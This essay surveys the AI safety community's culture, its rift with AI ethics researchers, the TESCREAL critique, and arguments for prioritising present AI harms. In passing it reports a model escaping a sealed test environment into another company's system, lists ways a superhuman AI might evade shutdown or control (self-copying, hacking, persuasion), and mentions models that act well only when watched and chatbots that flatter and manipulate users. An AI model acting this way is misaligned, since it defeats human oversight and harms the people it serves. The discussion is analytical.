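### A field that trains its own members

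Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how this community sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities:

- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- safety research
- prize competitions

They conclude that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and browses the forums. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually the student realises that the community that shaped these decisions also influences how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

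This account shows how someone could come to focus on superhuman AI without comparing it with pandemics or malaria. But clubs, forums and prizes are ordinary ways to build a field. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so their analysis cannot show that people in AI safety recruit harder or reason worse than people in those communities.

Some of the community's other habits are less ordinary. Much of its research appears on LessWrong or as preprints, without the outside review that journals require. Transformer quotes a researcher who found it much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. When the AI professor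 David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

There are practical reasons for this. AI changes so quickly that a result can be out of date after a three-month wait for a conference, and academics themselves complain about the quality of peer review in computer science. But a closed group can repeat its own mistakes. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues have compared research on deceptive AI with experiments in the 1970s that tried to teach language to apes. Scientists read too much into the apes' gestures because they badly wanted the apes to talk, and researchers who expect AI to scheme could make the same mistake with a chatbot.

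Donors seem to influence which topics the field studies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a neural network do) to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This is one critic's opinion, but it is plausible because students need advisers and advisers need grants. Transformer, which has printed such complaints, had little to gain from doing so, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

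It is harder to show that money produced the original concern. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 provides a rough test. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. People attracted only by his money would presumably have left. However, Open Philanthropy could still pay many of them, so the episode does not show what would happen if most of the funding disappeared.

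Pay and prestige are poor explanations for why the field's early members joined. In 2005 there were few jobs in the field, and many academics thought it was for cranks. Pay and prestige are more plausible explanations for why someone joins a company's well-paid safety team today.

### Do safety and ethics researchers read each other?

Safety researchers who worked closely with people who study present harms would regularly hear objections to their priorities, but two studies suggest that such collaboration is fairly uncommon.

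Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of these pairs. Randomly shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors raised the figure to 21.5%, so the two groups are further apart in the co-authorship network than chance would predict.

Roytburg and Miller find that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics, which they take as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But the share is still 86.4% when the labels are shuffled. A few prolific authors hold together almost any scientific network, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with a quarrel between the two fields.

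Co-authorship also doesn't measure how researchers influence each other through what they read. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) come closer to measuring this. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and the websites of laboratories and researchers. They then used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas.

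| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Reject the other field's framing | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Place its concerns alongside their own | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Try to join the two | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The public argument between the camps is therefore not typical of their research. Only 32 of more than 3,500 papers attack the other side's framing, 26 of them from ethics. Most of the rest ignore the other field or mention it in passing.

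Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this majority as "disengaged", which they define as deliberately refusing to engage, but their scores can't establish that the refusal is deliberate. A researcher writing about how to make image recognition work in fog may have no reason to discuss either extinction or discrimination. The figures show that a newcomer could read a great deal of safety research without meeting a serious argument for working on something else. The same is true of AI ethics, where such arguments are slightly rarer.

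### Does the focus descend from a bundle of ideologies?

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give the best-known critical account of where the focus came from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon), cosmism (which closely resembles extropianism), the rationalism of LessWrong, effective altruism and longtermism.

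Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute that Gebru founded, traces the motive for building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and some also promoted transhumanism. Gebru and Torres treat the fear of AGI as part of the same outlook, because people who expect a machine to create paradise can easily imagine one that destroys the world.

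Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, explains that they studied the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They identify four features that the movements share:

- common origins and overlapping members
- visions of both utopia and apocalypse
- discriminatory attitudes
- great influence, backed by tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires

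The account of origins is partly right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came out of the extropian mailing list, to which Bostrom sent a racist email in 1996. He apologised for it in 2023. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist. But Gebru and Torres also say that discriminatory attitudes are pervasive in these communities, and quotations from well-known members cannot establish how common an attitude is among thousands of people.

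The bundle is also a poor explanation of why anyone fears superhuman AI. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also place in it. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. They share some unusual assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine the future, so something else must explain why only one of them wants to stop the research. Brennan also points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

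Yudkowsky was already a transhumanist when he wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, so his transhumanism alone cannot explain why he later became afraid of it.

The fear is also older than the bundle. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, warned in 1960 about giving a machine a purpose that its makers did not want. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, decades before the extropian list began. Gebru and Torres could reply that the later movements created a research field and these warnings did not, which seems historically correct.

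Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is factual, and that whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years. Brennan slightly overstates the role of factual beliefs, since longtermism can change a person's priorities when the estimated risk is low, as Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with malaria nets showed.

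### Science fiction, religion and start-ups

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) puts more weight on culture. Grba argues that science fiction and laboratories influence each other, so engineers grow up wanting to build what novelists imagined. For example, Vernor Vinge, who helped to popularise the idea of a technological "singularity", was both a computer scientist and a novelist. Grba also sees religious longing in the hope that machines will abolish death, and commercial opportunism in an industry that rewards overpromising.

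Science fiction surely has some influence, as the popularity of Yudkowsky's fan fiction shows. But novelists also wrote about aliens, plagues and self-replicating nanomachines, so fiction doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy kept AI on its list and dropped nanotechnology.

Grba supports the comparison with religion by suggesting that readers can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning of a story. This works quite well on vague promises that AI will "solve" the economy, but it fails on a claim such as METR's that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, because outsiders can check the tasks and the times. Expecting the end of the world is also not religious in itself. Physicists who feared nuclear war pictured sudden destruction too, and the weapons they feared already existed.

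In a footnote, Grba separates AI safety research, which he says deals with making present systems reliable, from existential risk studies, which he criticises. His criticism therefore doesn't cover much of the technical work described so far. His evidence about funding needs to be read with care, because he names Elon Musk among the primary funders of Open Philanthropy, although its money has come mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

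Grba is more persuasive about who does this research. Citing Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers who study existential risk, he describes most scholars in the field as white men from wealthy Western countries. People with similar lives may overlook the same dangers. A researcher who has never lived under an abusive government, for instance, might find it easier to imagine a hostile AI than officials using AI against the public.

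### Do companies sell their products with talk of doom?

The simplest explanation based on self-interest is that frightening predictions make AI sound powerful. In a 2023 essay for Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing". A business that hears AI could end civilisation may decide to buy it before its competitors do. Calo added that discussing a hypothetical catastrophe is cheaper for a company than correcting biased software or paying for environmental damage.

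Some warnings sound like advertisements. The Future of Life Institute (2025) keeps a record of what AI executives say about extreme risks. Amodei has repeatedly warned about AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that could also be used to sell the technology. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

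*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Ball, makes the broader accusation that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public and set the terms of debate. Yet Ball also mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and the physicist Stephen Hawking's regular warnings, and neither man had an AI product to sell. MIRI was warning about superhuman AI well over a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The industry cannot have invented the fear, because the fear is older than its products, but it may have spread it much further.

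A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much higher bar for discussing AI's downsides than for claims about how good AI would be. If companies wanted talk of doom for publicity, they should be happy for their researchers to publish alarming results. The account is one person's recollection, but it fits the ordinary expectation that companies prefer good news. Companies that sell similar products have also taken opposite positions. When Amodei was warning of catastrophe, Meta's Nick Clegg wanted less speculation about it.

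Resignations are better evidence of sincerity, because people who resign give up a salary and sometimes friends. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

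Ball complains that journalists treated Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, as an authority just because he had helped to make the technology. Ball is right that resigning over a belief shows conviction but doesn't show that the belief is true. People who stay can be afraid too. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%.

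The community has also turned against one of its own companies. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

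Three years earlier, the same centre had published the one-sentence warning that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and three other Anthropic founders signed it. If the centre had been warning about extinction to help such companies, it would hardly have attacked the one with the strongest reputation for safety just as that company prepared to go public. The signatures on the attack are harder to interpret, because signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and some may have signed only because they disliked Anthropic.

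A company can still profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold. Calo thinks most signers of the 2023 warning were genuinely worried, and Ball suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth. Their best point is that companies choose which beliefs to promote. If an executive believes both that AI is dangerous and that responsible people should build it first, the publicity department can use both beliefs. Calo predicted that companies would respond to the risk of extinction with little more than vague reports, workshops and donations. OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 went further than that, but Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause when the promise began to hurt its business, as Calo would have expected.

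### How much should the community's agreement count?

This history affects how many independent opinions the worried experts represent, which matters to anyone who relies on their judgment that the danger is real. Concluding from it that superhuman AI is safe would be the genetic fallacy, because the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a danger has a 1% chance of being real, and that a well-informed person is twice as likely to be alarmed if it is real as if it isn't. If ten people become alarmed independently, each doubles the odds that the danger is real, and the chance rises from 1% to about 91%. If all ten took their view from the same blog, their alarm counts only once, and the chance rises to only 2%. If they belong to three separate groups, each with its own shared source, it rises to about 7%. Their agreement is weaker evidence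 still if people who stop worrying also leave the field.

By this reasoning, Hinton's alarm adds more evidence than another LessWrong reader's would, because he spent his career among people who built neural networks, and he took no part in the extropian mailing list. The superforecasters who ranked AI first among extinction risks also add some evidence, though their estimates were low. The thousands of AI researchers who answered surveys add less than thousands of independent opinions would, since many of them will have seen the same books and headlines.

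Readers have much less reason to discount evidence that outsiders can check. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Those ties are a reason to check METR's results, and Fithian's statistical analysis of time horizons checked some of them. Nobody has done the same for the claim that a superhuman system would seize power, so an outsider who accepts that claim relies more on the community's judgement.

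### Do the critics have interests too?

Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She says the company fired her, but Google said she had resigned. A year later she started DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Torres was a longtermist before becoming one of the movement's fiercest opponents and building much of a public career on criticising it. These backgrounds don't refute TESCREAL, just as Bostrom's friendships don't refute *Superintelligence*.

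AI ethics also receives industry money. Technology companies have sponsored the field's main conference, FAccT, which suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after the two leaders of the company's ethics team lost their jobs. The suspension suggests that the organisers were willing to displease a donor, just as the statement against Anthropic suggests that safety researchers are sometimes willing to criticise their friends.

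People who try to judge the dispute have ties too. Brennan's defence appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with funding from effective altruists. Kasirzadeh, who recommends that the two fields work together, is affiliated with Google DeepMind.

Roytburg and Miller found that ethics researchers also work mostly with each other, with 68% of their collaborations inside their own field, compared with 74% for safety researchers. When ethics researchers agree that extinction is a distraction, an outsider should therefore discount their agreement for the same reason, and perhaps by a similar amount. Nobody can say how large the discount should be. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that scholars have only partly mapped the culture of AI safety and have hardly started on AI ethics.

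## Why do other researchers put present harms first?

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries about AI were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious" (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). Someone could agree with him and still think Gebru's worries should come first. There are five main arguments for that ranking, and none of them depends on the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

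### People have already suffered the harms

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, point to evidence of wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They want policymakers to rely on solid scholarship about such harms, which researchers can study by examining records and talking to victims.

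Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) describes more recent cases, mostly from other outlets' reporting. One is an American attack on a school in Iran that killed scores of girls. Military staff had used Maven, an AI tool from Palantir, to cut target selection from hours to a few minutes. They assumed Maven would catch errors in the intelligence they gave it, but it did not.

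In spring 2026 an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials looked into the report and called the operation off. A source told CNN that AI had "almost started a war".

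People made the final decisions in both cases, and they might have made similar mistakes with older methods, so it would be wrong to blame AI alone for the deaths in Iran. But the cases are good evidence that AI can contribute to a disaster long before it is superhuman. Jacobin's figure that 95% of college students use AI for assignments is much weaker evidence of harm, since a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem may learn something.

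Good documentation shows that a harm is real, but the harm could still be smaller than an undocumented danger. We can't tell which is larger from the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI reports for 2025 either, because the count doesn't measure how many people each incident hurt.

### The victims have names

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini calls people harmed by AI "the excoded". In an interview with Syed (2023), *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she describes Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after face-recognition software misidentified her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had contractions in a holding cell. Three years earlier the same police force had wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Buolamwini also names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, who are Black, as are Woodruff and Williams.

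Five arrests are a tiny harm compared with human extinction, but Buolamwini worries that AI's mistakes often hurt people who already face discrimination, and that one person may suffer many of them. Software might deny the same family a job, a flat and adequate health insurance. This could shorten their lives, though nobody would record their deaths as caused by AI.

Many people think that helping the worst-off matters more than giving the same help to someone who is comfortable. That is a reason to care about Woodruff's case, but a stronger reason to buy malaria nets, because the children they protect are much poorer than most Americans. An AI catastrophe would kill disadvantaged people along with everyone else. The argument therefore supports reducing present suffering in general more than it supports work on the harms of present AI.

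### Researchers can check whether a remedy works

In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year after the first round, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%.

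The second test also covered Amazon, which the first had left out. In Duke Sanford's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Algorithmic Bias and AI Justice*, Buolamwini says Amazon's software performed about as badly as the worst systems had a year earlier. This suggests that public criticism, and not just general progress in the technology, made the other companies improve.

Police can still use accurate software to watch people unfairly, so Buolamwini also wanted companies to stop selling it to them. She told the Duke audience that every US company she had audited had done so by 2020, though in the interview with Syed she said only that they had "stepped back" in varying capacities. More than half a dozen cities restricted police use. The remedy was incomplete, since Detroit police still arrested Woodruff in 2023, but campaigners could see that and keep working on it.

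Nobody can run the same kind of test on a method for controlling superhuman AI. Researchers can test such methods on current models, for instance by checking whether a monitor catches deliberate deception, but they can't be sure the results will apply to much more capable systems. Work on present harms has a real advantage here, but a small problem with a reliable remedy may still matter less than a huge problem with a doubtful one.

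### Victims are owed something

Buolamwini complains that most discussions of AI governance leave out redress for people whom AI has already harmed. If a police force wrongly arrests a woman because of faulty software, it owes her compensation, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere.

People who might live in the distant future have no such claim yet, and some philosophers think they have no claim to be born at all. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people". On this view, if humanity died out, the people who were never born would not be victims.

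This is a serious objection to longtermism but a weak one to working on superhuman AI, because human extinction would also kill the about 8 billion people alive today. If the danger is only a few years away, nearly all its victims already exist and have as much claim to protection as Woodruff.

The duty to make up for a harm also falls mainly on those who caused or permitted it. That gives a police force or a software company responsible for harm a strong reason to put present victims first. It gives much less reason to a student who is choosing a career and has harmed nobody, although citizens may share some responsibility for what their police do.

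### Forecasts about AI have often failed

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, questions why journalists treat people who build AI as reliable guides to its future. He thinks Evan Hubinger's estimate that extinction within a decade is more than 10% likely looks "plucked out of thin air". He is just as doubtful about optimistic forecasts, such as the one by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about ten years.

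Experts have made plenty of bad forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still training radiologists.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that unknowns grow exponentially as people look further ahead, so planning quickly becomes impractical. They prefer to forecast the next few years and deal with harms that researchers already understand.

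Sceptics have made mistakes too. In 2023 Bender and Hanna wrote that language models had no ability to reason and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. AI's later results in mathematics contradict this. Most groups in Todd's comparison of forecasts also underestimated AI progress. A poor forecasting record is therefore a reason to consider a wider range of dates, including early ones, rather than to assume that superhuman AI is far away.

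The kind of claim an insider makes also matters. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Jacob Coxon's warning that humanity might not survive five more years, but he thinks Coxon was in a position to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

### Would fixing human mistakes be enough?

Some critics go further and argue that work on present problems would also address the risk of extinction. One account of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident fits their reasoning. In that incident, a model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment broke into another company's system. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that engineers had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On her account, OpenAI needed better security rather than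 a theory of superhuman machines.

Swoboda and colleagues call the general version the argument from human frailty. By "frailty" they mean ordinary human limitations, such as ignorance, carelessness and selfishness. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
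3. People can therefore reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superhuman AI.

It follows that there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues challenge the first premise by imagining several research teams that each behave responsibly but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty. This meets the objection but makes the premise almost empty. If every disaster involving technology counts as a result of human frailty, the premise doesn't help anyone decide which frailties to work on.

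The second premise is weaker than it looks. Fires need oxygen, but nobody prevents house fires by removing the air, and human frailty may be almost as hard to remove. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong.

A defender could reply that checklists and backup systems have made airlines very safe even though pilots aren't perfect. This is a good reply for accidents that people can learn from, but it is less reassuring if humanity gets only one chance to control a superhuman system.

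Step 3 follows from the first two, so it can be false only if one of them is. Hardly anyone would dispute step 4, but the ordinary reasons for being careful may not justify enough care. For example, a company has a commercial reason to protect its computers from thieves but may not think to protect them from its own model.

The fifth premise is the main problem. People may need to study disaster scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter. After the attack in Iran, an investigator might recommend that staff check a targeting tool's output by hand. That wouldn't help with an AI system that behaves well when people check it and badly when they don't, and nobody would look for such behaviour without first considering that it might happen. The best reply is that money is limited and would be better spent on preventing ordinary carelessness. But that requires an estimate of how much each kind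 of work would achieve, which the argument doesn't include.

### Would there be time to stop?

Richards and colleagues argue that humanity would have several chances to stop superhuman AI before it could kill everyone. They note that one species usually wipes out another by taking its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does none of these on its own and depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superhuman system would therefore have reason to keep people alive, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

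Swoboda and colleagues turn this into an argument with three premises. First, a superhuman AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. Second, the checkpoints include the five in the table. Third, people have a chance to intervene at each one. The conclusion is that people can prevent the disaster.

| Checkpoint | Why people could stop | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Building superhuman AI | They can choose not to | They may not recognise the danger or agree to stop |
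| Giving up control of its resources | They supply the energy and chips | It might get them by trading, hacking or persuasion |
| Automating the whole economy | This would take a long time | It might manipulate the existing economy first |
| Giving it access to weapons of mass destruction | Governments control them | It might break into military networks |
| Leaving it switched on | They can turn it off | It might copy itself, or society might depend on it |

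The objections to the last four checkpoints cast doubt on the first premise, because a very capable system might get round those checkpoints. Richards and colleagues have a strong answer, which is that the physical world changes slowly. Someone has to mine the metals, build the chip factories and maintain the power stations, and robots are improving more slowly than software. An AI that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon lose its electricity.

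This answer makes sudden extinction less plausible, but it does little to rule out loss of control. A superhuman system might keep people alive to maintain its power stations while preventing them from correcting it.

The second premise only lists checkpoints, so a missing one would not hurt the argument much. A more serious complaint is that the checkpoints are unequal. Swoboda and colleagues put most of their hope in the first one, which comes before anyone has built superhuman AI. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". But several companies are trying to build superhuman AI, and developers can't always predict which abilities a new model will have.

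An opportunity to intervene is not enough, although the third premise implies that it is. People have had opportunities to prevent climate change for decades without doing so. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models in 2023, no leading AI company joined. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence that a company will sometimes stop when it sees a warning, but they were temporary and did not require rivals to stop.

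Richards and colleagues also treat the checkpoints as warnings that the danger has become serious enough to be a global priority. They support some research in the meantime. Waiting would be reasonable if people could prepare quickly once a warning came, but an arms-control treaty can take years to negotiate.

### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

In both arguments, present harms and extinction are separate problems, and work on the first also helps with the second. Kasirzadeh questions whether they are separate. She calls an existential risk *decisive* if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superhuman AI seizing control. She calls it *accumulative* if it comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change is a rough comparison, because each emission does little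 harm but the total may cause irreversible damage.

In her explanation, something small goes wrong, such as an error in an automated trading system, and the effects spread to systems that depend on it. Each failure makes others worse, and eventually the whole network passes a threshold beyond which it can no longer correct itself.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of global wealth, and fake videos have made it hard to know whom to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

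Two position papers apply the idea to particular harms. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) suggests that society could become polarised and unstable if prosperity isn't shared and people learn less well. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) is about chatbots that flatter and manipulate users and collect their private information. These problems could reinforce each other. For instance, a chatbot that remembers a user's secrets can flatter them more effectively, and the user may then reveal more.

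One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the rapid global spread of Covid-19 as an example. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, because most economies recovered within a few years.

Another objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it makes her account more realistic than a story about a single machine. She recommends simulations and a network of agencies that would watch for early signs of trouble. Both proposals are sensible, but until someone carries them out, her scenario is at least as speculative as an AI takeover.

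Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a more specific gap in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where social reactions only make things worse, as though nobody would effectively resist. Real societies also push back against new technology. Buolamwini's audits led companies to improve their software, and cities restricted its use by police. Still, Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict before such AI arrives.

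If Kasirzadeh is right, researchers can't neatly choose between present harms and existential risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also argues against a sharp boundary between research on catastrophic harms and research on other harms. But the accumulative view doesn't make every present harm equally urgent, because Kasirzadeh acknowledges that only some social harms have existential implications. Someone persuaded by her argument might work on cyberattacks or disinformation before wrongful arrests. Buolamwini, by contrast, considers Woodruff's arrest an injustice whether or not it made the collapse of civilisation more likely.

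### What would they still disagree about if they agreed on the facts?

Much of the dispute comes from disagreement about future AI. In the earlier invented example, spending $10 million to slightly lower a 1% chance of extinction averted 8,000 expected deaths. Suppose spending the same money on making chatbots' medical advice safer would certainly prevent 2,000 deaths. Someone who counts only expected deaths among people alive today would choose to reduce the risk of extinction. But if the chance of extinction were 1 in 100,000, spending the money on reducing it would avert only eight expected deaths, and the same person would choose safer medical advice.

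The final estimates of the worried group and the sceptics in the 2023 debates differed by a factor of more than 150. A gap that large can outweigh many moral differences. For example, giving present victims five times as much weight would reverse the choice at a 1% risk, but not at a risk of 1 in 100,000.

Even if everyone accepted the 1% figure, they would still disagree about how to treat uncertainty, because the money has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some people may accept that gamble because it has the higher expected value, while others may prefer to save 2,000 people for certain, especially if the estimate of what the gamble would achieve is partly a guess.

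People would also still disagree about moral weights. Longtermists would add the lives of future generations to the first option, while someone who agrees with Narveson would not. Some people would give extra weight to victims of discrimination, or think that correcting an injustice matters more than preventing an equally harmful accident. Kasirzadeh suggests that such differences help explain the split between the two research communities. Many prominent writers on existential risk accept longtermism or effective altruism, views that researchers on social harms may find mistaken or irrelevant. As a technical reason for the split, she adds that discussion of existential risk grew up around AI agents that learn from rewards, while ethics research covered a wider range of systems.

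People who agree on the probability may also disagree about who should be responsible for reducing it. In his later article, Ball says the real argument against the industry's warnings is about how people frame the problem, not the numbers. He objects to descriptions of AI as a natural force that has "gone rogue", because they draw attention away from the company that built it. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could therefore choose different work. One might look for ways to detect deception in AI models, while the other might campaign to make companies pay for the damage their models cause.

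## Does attention to superhuman AI take attention away from present harms?

Many critics of the focus on superhuman AI make the *distraction argument*, the claim that talk of extinction from AI draws attention and resources away from present harms. If they are right, a researcher who looks for deception in AI models may gain at the expense of a campaigner who wants companies to pay for damage. This is a claim about cause and effect, so someone could accept it and still believe that the danger of extinction is real, or reject it and still put present harms first.

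The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how much coverage present harms would have received without warnings about superhuman AI. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year about the risks of AI, 90 of them about present harms. A famous scientist then warns of extinction, and the next year they publish 200, of which 140 are about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 90% to 70%, but the number has risen by 50. A critic could say that without the warning there would have been 160 such articles, and a defender could say there would have been only 100.

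### The argument step by step

The best-known version is the 2023 editorial in *Nature* that Huw Price criticised for dismissing a possible disaster too easily. It complained that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which benefits technology companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues combine the editorial with similar complaints by Timnit Gebru, David Thorstad and others. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

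- more hype about AI and more investment in it
- technology executives who dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves
- companies that steer public discussion towards future risks
- political leaders who aim their laws at future AI

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic of the argument has to reject at least one.

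Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Investment has soared | No evidence of this | Not necessarily |
| Dominant executives | Partly, but others are prominent too | Probably not, since they already had power | Lobbying for self-regulation could |
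| Companies stress future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | To some extent, if they played down present harms |
| Laws aimed at future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

They note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the boom and the increase in worry. This is convincing for 2023 but less so for earlier years, when donors worried about superhuman AI helped start some of the leading companies. Still, helping to start a company does not in itself make people ignore the harm its products do.

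In response to the charge that AI executives gain influence by talking about extinction, Swoboda and colleagues point to the tobacco and energy industries, whose leaders gained great influence over policy while playing down the risks of their products. These examples show that executives can become influential without talk of extinction, but such talk may still give them extra influence.

There is little evidence either way on whether companies use fear of future AI to distract from present harms. Two anecdotes from a large industry weakly suggest that they don't. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline, so Google was not ignoring present harms. Whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety,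 which a company trying to spread fear of future AI would have little reason to do.

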